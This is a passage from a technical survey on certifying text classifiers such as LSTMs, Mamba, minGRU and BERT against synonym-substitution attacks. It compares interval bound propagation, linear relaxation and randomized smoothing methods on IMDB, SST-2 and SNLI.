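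Xie and Alanwar construct a two-unit LSTM in which this happens although the true state settles. However small the uncertainty about each word, the box for the outputs ends up at least 0.94 wide. They also measured the growth in normally trained networks on IMDB, by letting the vector of a single word shift by 10^−10. The box covered half the possible range after 33 to 44 words in the LSTMs, and after 25 to 29 words in GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM. In the median review, the true effect of such a shift fades with distance. (Networks that read text in images show a similar contrast: in *STR-Cert* (2024), models with LSTMs lost their certificates faster as the allowed perturbation grew than a transformer that predicts all the letters in parallel.)

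Certified training can limit interval growth, at least on short texts. Jia and colleagues trained an LSTM to compare the first and last words of sequences of 3 to 10 words. The LSTM answered from its final state alone, so it had to retain the first word across up to eight replaceable ones. It still reached 100% certified accuracy. Presumably it learned to keep part of its state almost unaffected by the middle words, which would also keep the intervals narrow.

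However, eight words is an easy test. A box that grows by 20% per word is 4.3 times as wide after eight words, but about 7 × 10^15 times as wide after 200. The toy result shows that IBP training is compatible with memory, but it gives little idea of how much accuracy an LSTM loses on a film review.

### LSTMs with a limit of one to three replacements

A budget makes the problem easier, because the box can't start growing before the first replacement. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) use this in ARC, the method introduced in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*. ARC counts replacements much as the dynamic programming of Xu and colleagues does, but for each count it keeps a box of possible states instead of a lowest total. When two cases lead to the same count, ARC merges their boxes, which adds some looseness. For example, merging the ranges 1 to 2 and 10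 to 12 gives 1 to 12.

ARC also handles deleted and repeated words, but the IMDB comparison uses synonyms only. All the networks are LSTMs that read the review in both directions. Zhang and colleagues compared ARC with ASCC, the adversarial training method that searches the convex hull, and with the IBP training of 2019, which lets every word change. They could test every variant because the budget was only one or two words, so the robust accuracies are exact. These are the results in percent:

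| Training | Budget in the test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, no budget | 1 word | 76.8 | 71.0 | 67.0 |
| IBP, no budget | 2 words | 76.8 | 68.3 | 64.8 |
| ASCC, no budget | 1 word | 82.8 | 81.5 | 0.0 |
| ASCC, no budget | 2 words | 82.8 | 80.8 | 0.0 |
| ARC, 1 word | 1 word | 87.7 | 82.6 | 77.8 |
| ARC, 2 words | 2 words | 86.3 | 78.2 | 71.0 |

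The comparison includes no normally trained LSTM, but those in other studies score about 89% on IMDB. Relative to that figure, ARC lowers clean accuracy by 1 to 3 points, and IBP without a budget lowers it by 12. Every row uses the same type of network, so network type can't explain the difference between the two methods. Much of the accuracy loss comes from proving robustness to hundreds of simultaneous replacements rather than from using an LSTM.

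With up to two replacements, ASCC's robustness is measured by testing every variant, so the figures avoid the earlier concern that weak attacks may make adversarially trained networks look more robust than they are. ASCC is 10.5 to 12.5 points more robust than IBP without a budget, with 6 points higher clean accuracy. At a budget of two, it is also more robust than ARC. ARC can't certify a single review for the ASCC network, but testing every variant proves robustness at these budgets. Whether ASCC keeps its lead when every word may change is unknown.

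On SST-2, with a budget of three synonyms, the ARC-trained LSTM has 83.3% clean accuracy and the normally trained one 84.6%. The gap splits as follows:

84.6 − 73.3 = (84.6 − 83.3) + (83.3 − 77.9) + (77.9 − 73.3) = 1.3 + 5.4 + 4.6

The 1.3-point drop in clean accuracy is close to the sampling error for 1,821 sentences and smaller than the 5.1 points that an LSTM lost with plain IBP and no budget in the experiments with tighter bounds. The study has no LSTM trained adversarially against synonym substitutions alone on SST-2. An LSTM trained with HotFlip against up to two synonym substitutions and two stop-word deletions had 84.0% clean accuracy and 74.6% robust accuracy, compared with 82.5% and 77.0% for ARC.

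In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the LSTM has a bound slack of 4.6 points, against 32 for the certified word-level CNN of Huang and colleagues. The CNN has a clean accuracy of 81.7% and a robust accuracy of 76.5%, but Zhang and colleagues put its certified accuracy at only 44.5%. This is probably because ARC counts replacements across the whole sentence, while the CNN's bounds allow three in every group of five words. How closely the bounds match the replacement budget matters more than the LSTM's longer chain of calculations.

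As with the Transformer on SST-2, the best certification method depends on how the network was trained. POPQORN, which uses linear bounds for LSTMs, certified 28% of the first 100 SST-2 sentences for the normally trained LSTM, while ARC certified 5%. On the ARC-trained LSTM, ARC certified 67% and POPQORN 22%, partly because POPQORN crashed on 45% of the sentences. POPQORN took 12.7 minutes per sentence, and ARC took 0.17 seconds.

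The contrast with randomized smoothing is even larger. Zhang and colleagues trained an LSTM on IMDB with random replacements from *SAFER*'s synonym sets. At a budget of two words, smoothing certified 89.7% of the reviews and ARC certified 0.1%. However, smoothing guarantees only the majority vote, not the network's individual predictions.

### Networks with a simpler update

Mamba belongs to the state-space models, which read text one word at a time like an LSTM but update each stored number separately:

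new state = a × old state + u

Here a lies between 0 and 1. The network computes a and u from the current word and a few words before it, not from the state. minGRU, a simplified GRU, has an update of the same form.

Xie and Alanwar prove that IBP computes the exact range of the new state in this step, given the ranges of a and u. Suppose the old state lies between 1 and 2, a between 0.8 and 0.9, and u between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest new state is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.9 and the highest is 0.9 × 2 + 0.3 = 2.1. Both can occur, so the next update starts from an exact range. Because a is never negative, multiplying by it keeps the order of the states, and no stored number mixes with another, so the ranges include no combinations of values that cannot occur.

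The ranges of a and u can still be very loose. In minGRU, a is 1 − z and u is z times another number, but IBP lets a and u vary separately. Mamba multiplies several numbers that it computes from the same word. For tiny shifts of the word vectors, IBP overstated the possible drop in the score by a factor of about 1.6 for a normally trained CNN and 64,000 to 178,000 for three normally trained Mamba networks. Adding 4,096 neutral words in front of the review lowered Mamba's factor by 27% to 54%, so the looseness did not build up over a long text, although no theorem predicts this.

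In the networks that Xie and Alanwar checked after certified training, the factor was only about 1.7 to 1.9. Training had removed almost all the looseness, which required changing Mamba's weights far more than a CNN's. This gives little reason to expect Mamba to lose less clean accuracy than a CNN.

### Seven networks on IMDB

Xie and Alanwar trained seven kinds of network on IMDB against counter-fitted synonyms, with no budget. They cut reviews to 512 words and tested on 1,000 of them. The recurrent networks have two layers. These are results for six of the seven on the review alone, in percent. The IBP figures are means over three random seeds, and most of the figures for normal training come from one:

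| Network | Normal training, clean | IBP, clean | IBP, certified | Clean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 85.8 | 83.4 | 59.7 | 2.4 |
| CNN | 89.8 | 82.3 | 52.8 | 7.5 |
| minGRU | 86.0 | 67.6 | 52.3 | 18.4 |
| Mamba | 87.9 | 61.7 | 47.6 | 26.2 |
| LSTM | 89.4 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 42.0 |
| GRU | 90.7 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 43.3 |

The LSTM and the GRU give the same answer for every review, and that answer is right for 47.4% of them. Synonyms can't change a constant answer, so clean and certified accuracy are equal. When Xie and Alanwar fine-tuned three GRUs with a different robust loss, two again gave a constant answer, and the third had 89.4% clean accuracy but no certificates.

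The type of network doesn't seem to explain these figures fully, even though the simplest network lost least. The 2019 LSTM reached 63.0% certified accuracy, so LSTMs don't have to fail in this way. Mamba's clean accuracy also varied widely across its three runs (57.2%, 51.9% and 76.1%), which suggests trouble with the training.

A second experiment confirmed this. The schedule behind the table has 8,000 training steps. The new one has 21,000 and follows the recipe of Jia and colleagues, in which the boxes and the weight k grow steadily from the start. Xie and Alanwar ran both schedules on the same data, with these mean results in percent:

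| Network | Normal training, clean | Short schedule, clean | Short schedule, certified | Long schedule, clean | Long schedule, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| minGRU | 87.7 | 66.7 | 43.5 | 84.0 | 75.7 |
| Mamba | 88.2 | 60.0 | 48.0 | 82.1 | 76.1 |

The loss in clean accuracy falls from 21.0 to 3.7 points for minGRU and from 28.2 to 6.1 points for Mamba, with the same networks, synonyms and kind of bounds. Mamba's figure is uncertain because the 95% interval for its clean accuracy runs from 74.6% to 89.6%.

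The number of steps probably explains most of the gain in clean accuracy. Before settling on this schedule, Xie and Alanwar tried four 21,000-step schedules, training one Mamba and one minGRU on each. Mean clean accuracy on the development reviews was between 83.6% and 86.6% for all four, even for one that, like the short schedule, started with normal training and then grew the boxes geometrically.

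The chosen schedule had the highest certified accuracy, 75.2%, but the lowest clean accuracy. Another schedule reached 72.1% certified accuracy and 86.6% clean accuracy, less than one point below the roughly 87.4% that normal training gives on the same reviews. Each network was run only once, but the results suggest that much of the remaining loss in clean accuracy comes from choosing certified accuracy over clean accuracy.

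### Lower cost or longer texts?

minGRU's clean cost of 3.7 points is less than half the 8 points that the CNN lost in 2019, and its certified accuracy is slightly higher, against larger substitution sets. That would be good evidence for the newer design if a CNN had gone through the same training. Xie and Alanwar did not retrain the CNN, the LSTM or the GRU with the long schedule. On the short schedule, the CNN lost less than half as much clean accuracy as minGRU, and it may well have improved too. With EIBC's word vectors and better training settings, a CNN lost at most about 3.6 points of clean accuracy. There is therefore no sign yet that Mamba or minGRU reduces the clean cost below what a well-trained CNN can reach.

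The newer designs extend certification to much longer texts. Xie and Alanwar can certify a review that follows any number of copies of a 1,024-word passage, even if an attacker replaces words in every copy, and the computation doesn't grow with the number of copies. With ordinary IBP training, the minGRU networks from the long schedule kept such a certificate for only 11.1% of the reviews, because training on short texts doesn't penalise uncertainty that builds up slowly. With an extra loss term for long contexts and a limit on how long the state can persist, minGRU certified 72.2% and stayed above 80% clean accuracy on every seed, while Mamba fell below 78% on two of three. Because of the limit on persistence, however, the state of these networks holds no detectable trace of a review that is followed by 4,096 neutral words.

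## Fine-tuned pretrained models such as BERT

The drop in clean accuracy is measured against a normally trained copy of the same network. In practice, the alternative is often a much larger pretrained model such as BERT, fine-tuned (trained further) on the task. The certified CNN of 2019 has clean accuracy on IMDB about 10.5 points below BERT's, compared with 8 points below that of its normally trained copy. Interval bounds have not worked on BERT, but randomized smoothing can certify it with a weaker kind of guarantee. Published certified accuracies on IMDB range from 69% to almost 90%, mostly because studies differ in what they count as a synonym and as a certificate.

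### What a small network gives up

These are clean accuracies in percent. The certified networks are the 2019 CNN on IMDB, the word-level CNN trained against three synonyms on SST-2, and the bag-of-words network on SNLI.

| Task | Certified network | Same network, normal training | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 81 | 89 | 91.5 |
| SST-2 | 81.7 | 84.8 | 91.0 |
| SNLI | 79 | 83 | 92.1 |

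Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) measured the 91.5% for BERT in *Text-CRS*, and *SAFER* gives 91%. The SST-2 figure comes from *CluCERT* and is for Vicuna, an open language model with seven billion parameters, with the CluCERT defence applied. The sample of 2,000 examples is larger than the test set of 1,821 sentences, so some examples must come from elsewhere in the dataset. The SNLI figure is the highest in *WikiCheck*'s list.

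On IMDB, certified training accounts for 8 of the 10.5 points and the small network for 2.5. The small network accounts for most of the difference on SST-2 (6.2 of 9.3 points) and SNLI (9 of 13). A long review contains many clues that a simple network can add up, whereas the label of a single sentence or a sentence pair depends more on how the words combine.

The accuracy gaps to the best models of 2026 are probably larger, because BERT dates from 2018 and Vicuna was prompted without fine-tuning on SST-2. Even against BERT, the certified CNN makes more than twice as many errors on IMDB, misclassifying 19% of reviews compared with BERT's 8.5%.

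### Why interval bounds fail on BERT

The obvious remedy would be to train BERT itself with IBP. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, which introduces a smoothing method called CISS, tried this and lists the certified accuracy as "N.A." on both of its datasets. It attributes the failure to intervals that grow exponentially with depth until they are useless. One failed attempt doesn't prove that BERT can't be trained this way, because a bad training schedule can also ruin IBP training, as it did for the LSTMs that gave a constant answer. But BERT has several features that make interval bounds loose.

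One obstacle to certifying BERT with interval bound propagation (IBP) is its depth. The standard version has 12 layers, each with several matrix multiplications. If each layer made the intervals twice as wide as necessary, the final intervals would be 4,096 times as wide as necessary. The text networks that IBP has certified have only a few layers.

Attention also multiplies uncertain numbers by each other. Each word gets a query vector and a key vector, and the score between two words is the sum of the products of their coordinates. In the SNLI attention network, the premise words were fixed, so only one factor in each product was uncertain, but in BERT both are. Suppose a word's query and key are the same vector, with 64 coordinates that each lie between −1 and 1. The square of a coordinate can't be negative, but interval arithmetic gives it a range of −1 to 1. After the usual division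 by the square root of 64, the word's score with itself lies between 0 and 8, but IBP puts it between −8 and 8. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so the word's weight before rescaling can vary by a factor of about 3,000 over the true range and about 9 million over the IBP range.

In BERT, uncertainty about one word also makes the activations at every position uncertain after a single layer, because each position draws on all the others. In a CNN with five-word filters, replacing one word affects at most five filter positions.

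Layer normalization, which BERT applies throughout, divides the values at each position by their standard deviation. If the true deviation is 1 but the intervals run from 0.1 to 3, the limits after the division can be ten times too wide. Xu and colleagues avoided this in the small Transformer on SST-2 by removing the division before training. BERT's pretrained weights rely on the division, so removing it would damage the model.

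BERT's input is another obstacle for IBP, which needs one box per word. BERT splits rare words into pieces and gives each piece its own vector. A synonym may have more pieces than the original word, which shifts everything after it, and a box around vectors in fixed positions doesn't cover the shift. *SAFER* gives this as a reason why the 2019 methods don't apply to models like BERT.

Finally, pretraining does not keep boxes small. IBP training requires drastic weight changes even in small networks, and in BERT these changes might well destroy much of what the model learned from general text, which is the reason for using it.

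### Bounding Transformers directly

Linear relaxation handles attention better. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first method for Transformers. The method bounds each product xy between two planes, which are linear functions of x and y. If x and y both lie between 0 and 2, its upper plane is 2x. This bound is exact when x is 0 or y is 2, but at x = 2 and y = 0 it gives 4, although the product is 0.

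Tracing bounds backwards through attention takes a lot of computation because every position depends on all the others. Shi and colleagues therefore compute the bounds for attention layers in a forward pass and use the tighter backward calculation elsewhere. This reduces the backward computation by a factor proportional to the length of the text. The resulting bounds are much tighter than IBP's.

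Their guarantee covers a different region from a substitution set. They let the vectors of some chosen words each move up to a distance ε in any direction, and look for the largest ε at which the answer provably stays the same. To cover a synonym, ε must be at least the distance to its vector, and the region then includes many points that aren't word vectors. In the toy example, "good" at (1, 0) and "fine" at (0.6, 0.4) are 0.57 apart. Within that distance of "good", the sum of the coordinates can fall to 0.2, compared with 0.6 in the IBP box and 1.0 for each of the two words. With 768 coordinates, the difference is likely to be far greater.

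DeepT, introduced in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021), uses zonotopes, which represent each value as a midpoint plus multiples of shared unknowns. Terms with the same unknown can cancel, as they do in linear relaxation. Zhang and colleagues describe DeepT as a certificate against synonym substitution, but note that it works only when the number and size of the layers are limited, and that few methods of this kind can give tight bounds for a model the size of BERT.

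Work from 2026 has come closer to pretrained models. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) improves the planes for products. In the example above, 2y is also a valid upper plane, and it is exact at x = 2 and y = 0, where 2x is worst. The smaller of 2x and 2y is a valid bound and tighter than either alone, but it is not linear, so it can't pass through the later layers in the usual way. Liu and colleagues rewrite it with a ReLU, since the smaller of two numbers a and b equals b − ReLU(b − a). This lets them use the many known ways to enclose a ReLU between lines. One version of their method picks the better plane from the ranges of the inputs. A slower version searches for the best lines with an optimiser and stops as soon as the proof succeeds.

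Liu and colleagues tested ten models on sentiment data, with 140 verification tasks for each. One of the models was TinyBERT, a much smaller network trained to imitate BERT. For most tasks, the new bounds were clearly tighter than those of Shi and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues still chose as the state of the art to compare with six years later. They describe the verification of Transformers as "at a very early stage". Like Shi and colleagues, they certify distances around word vectors, which can't be converted into a share of reviews that are safe from synonyms.

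### Certifying a random vote

Randomized smoothing uses only the network's predictions. *SAFER* replaces every word of a review at random, classifies the result with BERT, repeats this thousands of times and takes the majority answer. The proof bounds how much an attacker can shift that vote.

SAFER draws a word's random replacements from its perturbation set, which is usually larger than its substitution set. To build the perturbation set, SAFER collects every word it can reach through chains of synonyms and keeps the 100 most similar to the original word, or all of them if there are fewer than 100.

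When an attacker replaces a word, the random draws for that position come from the new word's perturbation set. If the two sets have 99 of their 100 words in common, 99% of the draws could equally have come from the original set, so the change can move the vote by at most one percentage point. For several words, the overlaps multiply. The largest possible shift in any class's share of the vote is

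q = 1 − (overlap of word 1) × (overlap of word 2) × …

where each overlap is the smallest one that any allowed substitute can produce. The attacker can take q from the winning class and give it to the runner-up, so the answer is safe if the winner leads by more than 2q. With two classes, the winner needs more than 0.5 + q of the vote.

If 20 words each have an overlap of 0.99, then q = 1 − 0.99^20, or about 0.18, and the correct class needs more than 68% of the vote. With 69 such words, q exceeds 0.5 and even a unanimous vote cannot certify the prediction. But in a group of at most 100 words, all members have the same perturbation set, so the overlap is exactly 1 and replacing one member with another does not change the vote. SAFER can therefore certify long reviews with no limit on the number of replacements, as long as most of the replaceable words belong to small groups.

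This resembles the Synonym Encoding Method, which gives neighbouring words the same code. SAFER gives them the same random distribution, and it too loses accuracy when it treats too many words alike. *SAFER* varied the maximum size of the perturbation set for a CNN on IMDB, with these results in percent:

| Maximum size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47 | 65.58 |
| 50 | 88.48 | 77.32 |
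| 100 | 88.09 | 81.16 |
| 250 | 84.83 | 79.98 |
| 1,000 | 67.54 | 65.13 |

Small word sets overlap too little to certify much, while very large ones mix words with different meanings, and clean accuracy falls sharply. With sets of 100 words, the smoothed CNN's clean accuracy is only one or two points below the 89% to 90% of normally trained CNNs in other studies, whereas the 2019 CNN lost 8 points.

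Computing the exact vote is infeasible, so SAFER estimates it from 5,000 random versions of each review. To allow for sampling error, it requires the winner's lead in the sample to exceed 2q by about 4.6 percentage points. If the exact lead doesn't exceed 2q, the chance that SAFER mistakenly certifies the review is then at most 1%.

With BERT as the base model, SAFER certified 87.35% of 1,250 test reviews, compared with 79.74% for an IBP-trained CNN. Only 1.4 points of this gain come from the method, since SAFER with a CNN reached 81.16%. The other 6.2 points come from using BERT. The certified accuracy is less than 4 points below plain BERT's clean accuracy of 91%. This gap includes the clean accuracy lost to the certified method, the accuracy lost to substitutions, and the looseness of the certificate. The same gap for the 2019 CNN was 15 points.

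An attack by Jin and colleagues reduced plain BERT's accuracy to 20.1%. *SAFER* argues that the smoothed model must keep at least 87.35% accuracy under the same attack. This guarantee holds only if the attack stays within SAFER's substitution sets, but the original attack uses different rules for selecting synonyms.

The result doesn't hold on every task either. On Amazon reviews with five possible labels, SAFER's certified accuracy with a CNN was only 24.92%, though still well above IBP's 14.00%.

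### Why the IMDB figures disagree

CISS reached 76.45% certified accuracy on IMDB in 2022, the best result in its paper's comparison, where SAFER reached 69.20%. Two years earlier, SAFER had reported a figure 11 points higher than CISS's.

CISS combines IBP with randomized smoothing. A small CNN turns the text into a vector, and IBP computes an upper limit on how far any combination of synonyms can move that vector. BERT then classifies many copies of the vector with normally distributed noise added, and the most common class becomes the prediction. With a noise level of 1, the prediction is safe against movements of up to 1.28 if that class wins 90% of the votes, and up to 2.33 if it wins 99%. The review is certified if the IBP limit is smaller than this safe distance. Training adds a penalty whenever the limit comes too close to the safe distance. IBP only has to be applied to a shallow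 network because smoothing covers the 12 layers of BERT.

The table below gives certified accuracy on IMDB in percent. SAFER, CISS and Text-CRS use BERT, and IBP uses a CNN. The 2023 row comes from Zhang and colleagues and gives accuracy at their lowest noise level.

| Year of study | Substitution sets | IBP | SAFER | CISS | Text-CRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | SAFER's | 79.74 | 87.35 | – | – |
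| 2022 | Jia and colleagues' | 68.60 | 69.20 | 76.45 | – |
| 2023 | SAFER's | – | 86.4 | 84.8 | 89.6 |

Most of the disagreement comes from the substitution sets. Moving from SAFER's sets to those of Jia and colleagues lowers SAFER's score by 18 points and IBP's by 11. When Zhang and colleagues went back to SAFER's sets, SAFER rose to 86.4% and CISS to 84.8%. CISS leads SAFER by 7 points on Jia and colleagues' harder sets but trails by 1.6 on SAFER's easier ones, and the 1.6-point gap is about the sampling error for 500 reviews.

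The 2022 comparison calls the sets of Jia and colleagues "more complicated" than SAFER's. It uses them without the language-model filter, and this omission makes them harder still. Its IBP result of 68.60% is in line with the other results for the 2019 CNN without the filter.

SAFER is affected more than IBP because of how it groups words. The synonym chains in the sets of Jia and colleagues produce one very large group, in which the 100-word perturbation sets of two neighbours differ, so every replacement there adds to q. Making the sets large enough to coincide would put words of praise and criticism in the same set. SAFER's own sets have the same problem to some extent. Clean accuracy dropped between sizes 250 and 1,000, so at least one group must have had more than 250 words. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* makes a similar criticism and shows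 SAFER's clean accuracy falling from 96% to 82% as the noise increases. That curve is probably for Yelp, because plain BERT scores less than 96% on IMDB.

Differences in protocol matter less. SAFER used 5,000 votes per review at 99% confidence, and CISS used 30,000 at 99.9%. More votes shrink the safety margin and higher confidence widens it, but overall CISS needs the smaller margin. The way BERT is trained may also contribute. SAFER froze BERT's lower layers and trained only the top layer on randomly altered reviews. In CISS, BERT receives a noisy vector decoded by another small network instead of the words themselves, so it can probably use less of what it learned in pretraining.

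(One detail of the 2022 comparison looks odd. SAFER's accuracy under attack equals its certified accuracy to the second decimal on both datasets. That could happen only if the attack succeeded on every correctly classified review without a certificate.)

BERT has so far shown no advantage in certified accuracy on comparable sets. EIBC, which retrains the word vectors, certified 84.78% of IMDB reviews with a CNN, 8 points more than CISS did with BERT. The two studies may not have used identical sets, but their results for the plain IBP-trained CNN differ by less than a point, so the sets seem similarly difficult.

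#### Text-CRS

Text-CRS has the highest certified accuracy reported for IMDB among these methods, at 89.6%. At the lowest noise level, its smoothed BERT scores 91.52% on unaltered reviews, the same as plain BERT. At the two higher levels, clean accuracy falls to 90.42% and 88.68%, and certified accuracy falls to 83.6% and 78.8%.

But these certificates may cover far fewer replacements. Text-CRS sorts each word's synonyms by similarity and counts steps down the list, so replacing a word with its fourth-closest synonym takes four steps. The certified radius is the largest total number of steps guaranteed not to change the vote's result. Zhang and colleagues do not state a radius for the 89.6%, and they report that certified accuracy falls as the required radius grows, so the figure probably counts every review with any certificate.

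The Text-CRS formula also limits the radius. At the lowest noise level, the radius is at most about 89 steps, even if all 100,000 votes agree. Replacing 100 words with their closest synonyms takes 100 steps, and the average IMDB review in the Text-CRS data has 215 words. Many long reviews therefore can't get a certificate against unlimited replacement at this noise level, whereas SAFER and CISS count only reviews that have one. At the highest noise level, the limit is about 440 steps, but certified accuracy is 11 points lower. Text-CRS may still be the better method against an attacker with a small budget.

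#### CluCERT on SST-2

*CluCERT*, from December 2025, keeps some words of a sentence and replaces the others with synonyms. It discards variants whose meaning seems to have changed, classifies the rest with a large language model, and takes a vote over the predictions. With Vicuna, its clean accuracy on SST-2 is 91.0%, compared with 84.2% and 90.4% for two earlier smoothing methods in the same test. The loss in clean accuracy is unknown because there is no figure for Vicuna without a defence.

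The certificates come from a different model, ChatGPT-3.5, and hold for an average of 1.58 replaced words per sentence. *CluCERT* shows certified accuracy only as a curve. The proof contains a factor for the worst case over all sentences, but in practice CluCERT replaces this factor with an estimate from the original sentence, assuming that two events are roughly independent. If the assumption fails for a sentence, that sentence's certificate may be wrong.

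The second gap in the proof is its assumption that the original and altered sentences produce the same variants once a changed word is hidden. CluCERT fills the hidden position with synonyms of the word it replaces, and the attacker's word can have different synonyms from the original. SAFER measures this difference with its overlaps, but CluCERT's formula has no term for it. The average of 1.58 words is therefore better read as an estimate of robustness than as a proved limit.

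None of these smoothing studies covers SNLI. A model with good certified accuracy on SNLI could still miss real changes of meaning. BERT missed such changes on MultiNLI after training with SAFER's substitutions.

### How a smoothed certificate differs from an IBP certificate

Unlike an IBP certificate, a smoothed certificate covers only the vote, and BERT's prediction on a single text remains as easy to change as before. Under an attack from the convex-hull method ASCC, plain BERT's accuracy on IMDB was only 5.68%. The guarantee requires running the vote for every text, including those nobody has attacked.

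IBP's proof is also certain, apart from computer rounding errors, while a smoothed certificate can be wrong because of unlucky sampling. At 99% confidence, if 1,000 reviews all failed the condition for a certificate, up to 10 of them might still get one on average. However, raising the confidence to 99.9% needs only about 40% more votes for the same margin.

The votes themselves take more computation. SAFER needs 5,000 runs of BERT per review, CISS about 30,000 and Text-CRS about 100,000, whereas IBP needs the equivalent of two runs of a small network. At 100 texts per second, the three voting methods take 50 seconds, 5 minutes and 17 minutes per review. This helps explain why the studies tested SAFER on only 1,250 reviews and Text-CRS on only 500. A vote without a certificate can use fewer runs, but it still takes many times as much computation as a single prediction.

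Smoothing works with any classifier, including one available only through a company's API. However, its bound can understate a classifier's robustness, even with unlimited sampling. *SAFER* proves that this bound is the tightest possible given only the vote shares, because for any shares there is some classifier whose votes an attacker could shift as far as the bound allows. BERT is probably far from that worst case, but proving it would require bounds on the network's internal computations.
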